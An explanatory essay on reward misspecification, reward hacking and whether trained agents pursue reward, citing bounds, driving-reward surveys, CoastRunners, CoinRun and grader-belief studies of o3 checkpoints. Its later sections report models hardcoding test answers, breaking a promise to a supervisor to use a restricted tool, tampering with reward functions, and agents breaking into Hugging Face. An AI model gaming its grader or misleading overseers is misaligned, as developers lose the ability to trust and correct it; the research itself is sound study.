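Suppose the designer's true reward is R, and the agent learns from an approximation, R̂, that is never wrong by more than ε. If we hold the policy fixed, the agent goes through the same states whichever reward we count. The two totals can therefore differ by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second, and so on:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

V is the policy's value under R, and V̂ is its value under R̂.

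Training also changes the policy. The agent ends up with π̂, the best policy under R̂, when the designer wanted π*, the best policy under R. We can split the resulting loss into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first and third parts are each at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle part can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R̂. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives both results as part of a more general theorem and proves that the bound for a fixed policy can't be improved.

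With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 1 and 2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the agent loses at most 2% of that. An agent can lose the full 2. Suppose it chooses between two loops that earn 0.51 and 0.49 per step, and R̂ gives 0.50 for both. If the agent picks the second loop, it loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

A loss of 2 matters much more when the total available reward is small. Suppose finishing a task earns a single reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If R̂ adds a mistaken 0.01 to every step before the end, waiting forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as finishing at once, so the agent has no reason to finish.

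### Accurate on average

Developers rarely know the largest error of a learned reward. They usually measure its average error on data similar to its training data, and a low average can hide a large error on something rare. Suppose a system can give three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
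| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is only 0.001, and the learned reward has a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward. But the bad answer has the highest learned reward. An agent that maximises the learned reward always gives the bad answer, so it earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 0.8.

A low enough average error would rule this out. If the average error is e and every option makes up at least a share p of the data, no single error can be larger than e/p. To guarantee that every error is below 0.01 in this example, the average would have to be below 0.00001. With a million options, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data, so the average would have to be below 0.00000001. A chatbot has far more than a million possible answers, so its average error would have to be lower still.

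Optimising a policy against a learned reward changes the agent's behaviour, and so changes which of the reward's errors matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true reward that the resulting policy earns, instead of by its prediction error on the original data.

### Staying close to the data

Developers often try to limit this change by penalising the agent for moving away from a reference policy, such as the language model before training. The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the reference ones. The best policy then has the form

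π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

where π_ref(a) is the reference probability of answer a, and r(a) is its learned reward. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the reference policy gives the three answers as often as they appear in the data, the results are:

| β | Good | Ordinary | Bad | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.531 | 0.530 |
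| 1 | 13.0% | 86.8% | 0.2% | 0.540 | 0.538 |
| 0.1 | 65.7% | 29.4% | 4.9% | 0.721 | 0.673 |
| 0.05 | 63.8% | 1.4% | 34.8% | 0.865 | 0.517 |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.004 |

A moderate penalty improves the answers. But at β = 0.05 the true reward is already below its starting point, and at β = 0.02 it has collapsed. The learned reward rises in every row, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell when to stop.

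Making the bad answer rarer in the data gives only limited protection. In this example, it becomes more common than the good answer when β falls below about 0.043. If it were a thousand times rarer in the data, the threshold would be about 0.017. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the answer's frequency, so a modest weakening of the penalty cancels out a large drop in that frequency.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) changes the reward model instead, using importance weighting to give more weight to training examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. In the row for β = 0.05, the bad answer would count about 350 times as much as in the original data, so training would strongly push the reward model to correct that answer's score. But weighting can't correct errors about behaviour that never appears in the data.

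### Hackable rewards

Instead of asking how large the errors are, we can ask whether improving the policy by one reward could ever make it worse by the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use this idea to define when a pair of rewards is hackable. For a given environment and set of policies, R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

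V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

where V₁ and V₂ are the policies' values under the two rewards. If one reward ranks two policies as equal and the other doesn't, that pair of policies doesn't make the rewards hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy is the reward that the robot receives in place of the true one:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
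|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic alone over the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone |

A designer can safely leave out the kitchen in the first row, but only if the robot never randomises. A robot that cleans the attic half the time has a higher proxy value than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.5 versus 0) but a lower true value (0.5 versus 1), so allowing randomisation makes the rewards hackable.

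Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot may use any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Value is linear in how often the robot takes each action in each state, so each reward has one direction in which value rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also leave room for small changes in every direction.

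For finite sets of policies, they prove that any reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without being constant. (A later paper on world models points out that this needs one more condition, which excludes some degenerate sets.)

This definition ignores how much the agent loses. If a reward is wrong by at most ε everywhere, it can reverse the order of two policies only when their true values differ by less than 2ε/(1 − γ). Such a reward is almost always hackable, even though the loss is limited. The definition also counts reversals that training is unlikely to find, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory do more good by solving climate change, but its proxy reward would rank that below washing dishes.

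A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several environments. Optimising these proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In the table of β values, the policy at β = 0.05 meets this definition, but the policy at β = 0.1 doesn't, even though it gives the bad answer 49 times as often as the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but obtains a guarantee by comparing only two policies, the reference policy and the best one under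 the repaired reward.

### Errors in a world model

An agent can also have the correct reward but predict the wrong consequences. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to their actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition of hackable rewards to this case. Two world models are exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another under the first model and a lower value under the second.

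The main theorem is similar too. If the agent can make small changes to its policy in every direction, any two world models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one ranks them all as equal. The proof is harder because value isn't linear in a world model's probabilities. For finite sets of policies, the paper finds tasks in which the only unexploitable pairs are those that rank the policies identically.

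Errors in a world model can do far more damage than errors in reward. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, and suppose the world model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step. If rewards are correct and run from 0 to 1, Lobel and Parr's theorem bounds the error in a policy's value by

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can change a value by 49.7 out of 100, while an error of 0.01 in every reward can change it by only 1. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step forever, but its model predicts a 1% chance at each step of entering a state that earns nothing from then on. The true value is 100, and the predicted value is about 50. The transition error has a larger effect because it changes the predicted rewards on every later step, while a reward error affects only the step on which it occurs.

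*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose the designer accepts reversals unless the difference in value is greater than 1 under both models. With a 1% model error, the agent can plan 11 steps ahead (γ of about 0.91). To plan 100 steps ahead, it would need a model with an error of at most about 1 in 9,800.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

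Reward errors in real projects are often large enough to find by hand. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre and loses 100 per crash. A parked car earns 0, and a car that crashes once every 100 km also averages 0. If the car crashes less often than that, driving has a higher return than staying parked.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this kind of check to published research. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, often by writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three drives: one that crashes halfway, one that never leaves its parking place, and one that succeeds. Knox and colleagues list the results in an appendix, including these:

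| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |

(The appendix gives −515.71 for the crash in the first row, but its formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the crash rate it reports.)

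Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher score than staying parked. In the CARLA row, the car gets 1 per metre, so driving half of a one-kilometre route is worth 500. It loses only 0.00002 for a complete wreck and 2 for leaving the lane. In the last row, crashing and running out of time each carry a penalty of 50, and a parked car also loses reward at every step for not moving at the desired speed.

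The other two rewards rank the three drives correctly but tolerate an enormous amount of risk. For the intersection task, a success rate of 83.5% makes driving exactly as good as staying parked:

0.835 × 0.8 + 0.165 × (−10.1) ≈ −1

This corresponds to a crash every 0.11 km. For driving through a crowd, the break-even rate is a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates for American drivers and found that even the most cautious of the nine rewards allows crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds have them. By that estimate, these teenagers crash roughly once every 2,000 km, so the simple reward of 1 per kilometre would need a crash penalty of about 2,000 to match even their level of safety.

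The exact figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but most of the failures are too large for other reasonable assumptions to reverse. One of the seven failures comes from a racing game, where road safety isn't the aim. Discounting would make the problem worse in many cases. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash one minute away counts for only 0.2% of its penalty.

A fixed crash penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a competent driver. One defence of small penalties is that a beginner crashes so often that a realistic penalty would teach it never to drive, but Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the car improves.

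They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour thought to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. They studied eight of these 13 or more papers closely, and none explained how it kept such bonuses from changing the best policy. Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. If reward is proportional to distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would prefer the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the complaint that researchers on autonomous driving give too little attention to reward design.

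### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example of a plausible reward that failed. The researchers assumed that the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, would reflect how well an agent trained on it raced. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress.

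The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any agent could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, like the bonus that kept Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circling. The case also resembles the example with three kinds of answer, because people who play the game mostly try to finish, so their scores reveal little about how many points a boat can earn in the lagoon.

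*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, in which an agent exploits a bug or an unintended gap in the rules. The boat did not rely on a bug, so the remedy is to change the reward. Language models that pass programming tests without solving the problem can exploit either kind of flaw.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Each number in the driving rewards can look reasonable by itself, since a car should make progress and a penalty of 50 or 100 for a crash sounds severe. The mistake becomes visible only when someone adds up the rewards for a whole drive. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends choosing two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and checking that their returns match that ranking. He calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. In his simplest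 example, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes on the fifth. Its return is 3, while a parked car's return is 0.

When outcomes are uncertain, a reward has to get the sizes of returns right as well as their order. Knox gives another reward under which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. The order is correct, but a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so driving ranks above staying parked. The break-even point is a crash on one trip in six. If the designer would accept at most one crash in 10,000 trips, the return for a crash has to be about −100,000. Some training programs clip large rewards to a narrower range, which would undo a penalty of that size.

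The designer also has to think of the right trajectories to compare. In CoastRunners, comparing a finished race with an abandoned one would have exposed the problem only if someone had thought of circling in the lagoon. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest taking a trajectory from a trained agent, removing the unwanted behaviour with as few other changes as possible, and calculating the returns of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

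## Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Even a reward that ranks every trajectory correctly does not determine what the trained agent will pursue. In the 4×3 grid, the same nine arrows are consistent with both "reach the +1 exit" and "reach the top right corner". Researchers disagree about which goal more capable systems will learn when several fit their training, and about whether the reward itself is likely to become the goal.

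### Optimised and optimising

In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik points out that a system optimised for an objective need not be optimising for it. People have refined bottle caps to seal bottles well, but bottle caps have no goals. Evolution selected humans for replication, and humans do pursue related goals, such as starting a family, but few care about replication itself. If most did, far more people would donate sperm and eggs. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely to mean the goal a system pursues.

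His main example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the exit door of a maze. In training, the door is always red. The developers then freeze the policy and put the agent in new mazes with blue exit doors and red objects. The agent might still find the exits, walk into walls because the mazes look unfamiliar, or navigate competently to the red objects. An agent that finds the exits and one that goes to the red objects could have received identical rewards throughout training, so whatever goals they have must depend on their policies.

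Mikulik adds that a policy normally chooses each action without seeing the reward, which the training program uses only between actions. He concludes that the reward can't be the policy's objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. This conclusion is too strong, because a policy could pursue a reward that it only predicts, just as Hibbard cares about dogs he can neither see nor hear. But the argument does show that a policy can perform well without representing its reward.

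### What an update does with the reward

Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train most language models with reinforcement learning, show where the reward goes. After an action a in state s, the program changes the policy's settings, θ:

new θ = θ + η × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π is the direction to change the settings to make that action more likely. G is the return from that step onwards, and η scales the update. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes training as reinforcing each action in proportion to its return. Many programs use the advantage in place of G. Either way, the program only multiplies the update by this number and can then discard the number.

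Suppose a very simple maze agent scores each object as

w₁ × (how red it looks) + w₂ × (how much it looks like a door)

and picks one of two objects with probability logistic(difference in scores). In training it chooses between the exit, which has a redness of 1 and a "doorness" of 0.5, and a blank wall, which has 0 for both. Choosing the exit earns 1 and choosing the wall earns 0. Both weights start at zero. Each success raises w₁ twice as much as w₂, because the redness is twice as strong, and choosing the wall changes nothing. By the time the weights are 2 and 1, the exit scores 2.5 and the agent picks it 92% of the time.

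When the agent must then choose between a red ball and a blue door, the ball scores 2 and the door 0.5, so the agent picks the ball 82% of the time. The reward was correct, but it strengthened everything that had contributed to the successful choices, and redness had contributed most. Doubling the reward would have made the updates larger without changing their direction.

### Turner's stronger claim

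In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a goal, because it changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led to it, whereas a utility function describes how good outcomes are. He also predicted that agents trained with methods like the one above would not come to value reward as their main goal. He exempted idealised planners that maximise a reward input, such as AIXI.

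One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, and its decisions by then aim at a clean room, it will leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing instead of cleaning. Hibbard's agents similarly decline to rewrite their utility functions.

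There are two standard arguments that trained agents pursue reward. The first is that reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner answers that such proofs assume the agent tries every action often enough. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted, however rewarding the drug would have been. The second argument is that training selects agents for high reward. But it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as reaching red doors when the rewarded doors are always red. Evolution also selected for replication, but didn't produce people who pursue replication.

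These answers show that an agent trained on reward doesn't necessarily pursue reward. It could still be likely to, depending on which computations the network has available for training to strengthen.

### The agent that ran right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports failures like the one in Mikulik's maze. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the right end of the level.

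In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that ignored the coin and only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

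The agent's value estimates didn't describe its goal either. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent together with a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates were highest for positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. An agent aiming for the states with the highest estimates would have stopped at the wall, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

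They also built a version of Mikulik's maze. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening a chest, which required a key. An agent trained where keys were scarce still collected every key when there were twice as many keys as chests, so it was pursuing a means to the reward even when extra keys brought no benefit.

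To tell whether an agent had learned the wrong goal or was just incompetent, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of its path through a grid. Either it was heading for a particular square, or it was following a fixed rule with no destination. By this measure, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point had a 7% probability.

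Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In both cases, "go right" and "get the coin" sometimes earned different rewards, so training could reinforce one more than the other.

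This is good evidence that a correct reward doesn't determine the goal an agent pursues, but weak evidence about whether an agent could come to pursue reward, because these small networks had learned only from game images and had no need to represent a reward process.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A policy can track changes in its reward if it has the right inputs. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1, and the rewarded lever changes after every 20 pulls. A network with no inputs can only learn a fixed probability of pulling each lever, so it gets the reward half the time on average. If the network instead receives its last pull and the resulting reward as input, it can learn to repeat a rewarded pull and switch after an unrewarded one, and so get the reward on 19 pulls out of 20. Its behaviour will then keep tracking the reward even if its weights stay fixed after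 training. An ordinary policy-gradient method can produce such a network, because tracking the reward brings more of it.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalises this point, predicting that a motivation will gain influence in training to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Suppose a coding model's reward is the number of tests it passes, and one of ten tests is faulty. A model that aims to write a correct program passes nine, while one that aims to pass the tests, or to get whatever the grader rewards, can pass all ten. Training on a flawed reward therefore pushes the model away from the goal the developer intended.

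In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, systems with three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker aims for the reward or something very close to it. Another system might have a long-term goal of its own and seek reward as a means of surviving training. A third might have a set of narrower drives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and sounding polite in conversation, that together produce the same behaviour. So Mallen and Shlegeris agree with Turner that selection alone doesn't ensure that a system pursues reward.

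They think variety in training makes the patchwork less likely. In the maze agent, each success strengthened every feature that had contributed to it. A language model might also have a feature that estimates what the grader will reward. If training covers a hundred kinds of task, a habit specific to one kind gets strengthened on about one task in a hundred, but this estimate could be useful on all of them. It would also help with a new task for which the model has no habits yet. However, trying to do what the user asked is just as general, and it earns as much reward wherever the grader is accurate.

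Training can also strengthen only the behavior a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many models probably finish training without discovering ways of cheating that would have earned more reward. A model's prior knowledge therefore matters a great deal. A CoinRun agent starts with no knowledge, while a language model has already read about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward.

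Training on more varied levels helped with the coin because running right sometimes missed it. More variety may not help here. A model that correctly predicts its grader's preferences earns full reward however varied the tasks are, so training never penalises it for choosing its answers that way.

### Exploiting a specification and seeking the signal

Language models often cheat on programming tasks, which many people took as a refutation of Turner. In a later reply, he argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two things. The first is exploiting a specification, as when a model writes the expected answers to the unit tests into its program instead of solving the problem. The second is seeking a high reward number for its own sake, in which case the model would overwrite its reward function rather than do the task. He says nearly all observed cases are of the first kind, which his essay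 wasn't about.

The boat in CoastRunners exploited its reward specification without representing a reward process. Hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is a property of a pair of reward functions, not evidence about an agent's motives. Motives are hard to infer even when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning. According to Turner, the model could be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, imitating texts about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

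Turner concedes that he was wrong to argue in 2022 that reward could become a network's main goal only if the network sought it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. The argument doesn't apply to language models, which know the concept before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, for this reason and two others. Models may imitate the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI, and giving a model whatever priorities one likes has proved easier than he expected. He still holds that reward is not by definition a goal, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal.

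He would count that last prediction as wrong if a credible published study showed a system that met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings.
- The preference came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
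- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

Turner supports his view with an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude in stages meant to lead it towards modifying its own reward function. He counts 8 modifications in 33,000 trials, even though the function was obviously broken. That suggests that this model did not readily tamper with its reward function. The result is weaker evidence about motives, because a model could care about reward and never think of tampering. Turner acknowledges that there is no experimental data on systems that seek reward by other means.

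### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to study some of those other means. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. If a model does this, changing that belief should change its behaviour.

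The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated a false claim as true. Stating the claim in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, never how AI systems behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

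One belief at a time wasn't enough. A model that came to believe that the grader liked a certain coding style might assume that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. In one copy of the model, they instilled the belief that the grader preferred style f and the other party preferred the opposite. In a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

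gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the training was weak or the method is limited.

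They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences on arbitrary matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

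In a further test, the conflict was between honesty and finishing a task. The model needed a restricted tool to finish, but first had to promise a supervisor never to use it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
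| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. With that belief, the model usually kept its promise, even though it also believed that the company's leadership preferred the opposite. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed, showed the same pattern.

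A more capable model might simply make better use of what it has read, and the late checkpoint did mention the documents' claims more often in its reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the coding-test runs in which the model recalled those claims correctly, the grader's influence still grew. But this filter discarded almost all of the early checkpoint's runs on many tests. The change was smaller in the comparisons without a grader, which is better evidence against a general improvement in recall. These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

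Turner distinguishes exploiting a specification from seeking a grader's approval, but results from this method also suggest that training that rewarded the first increased the second. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass the tests without doing the work. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the cheats that the trained models had learned.

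Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that steering the model away from this representation changes its behaviour and lowers training reward. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored.

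### Reward as an end or a means

Højmark and colleagues show that o3's behaviour became more sensitive to its beliefs about graders during that training run. A policy does not have to represent the process that rewards it, but o3 increasingly acted on such a representation. This counts against any view that reward only builds task-specific habits.

The study doesn't meet Turner's test. In the promise task, a model that broke its promise also completed the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. The measure also didn't require any attempt to influence the reward signal. Another of the researchers' examples comes closer to such a choice. A user asked a late checkpoint for an odd number, a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered with an even number. But in the researchers' tests for reward-seeking, the early and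 late checkpoints chose the option the grader favored in 39% to 42% of runs, well short of 70%.

Højmark and colleagues' definition also deliberately covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. Both would break the promise when the grader rewards finishing and keep it when the grader rewards honesty, but they could behave very differently once no grader had power over them.

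An experiment that Redwood Research calls an "honest test" might distinguish a model that wants only reward in the present task from one that wants to keep its influence after training. The developers truthfully offer the model control of its own reward in an isolated setting, and the model can work out that accepting may lead them to retrain it or not release it. The reward-seeker should accept, while the other model should refuse even though it would give up reward. The test depends on the model believing the offer. A reward-seeker that expected the developers to interrupt it would also refuse, so an acceptance would be more informative than a refusal.
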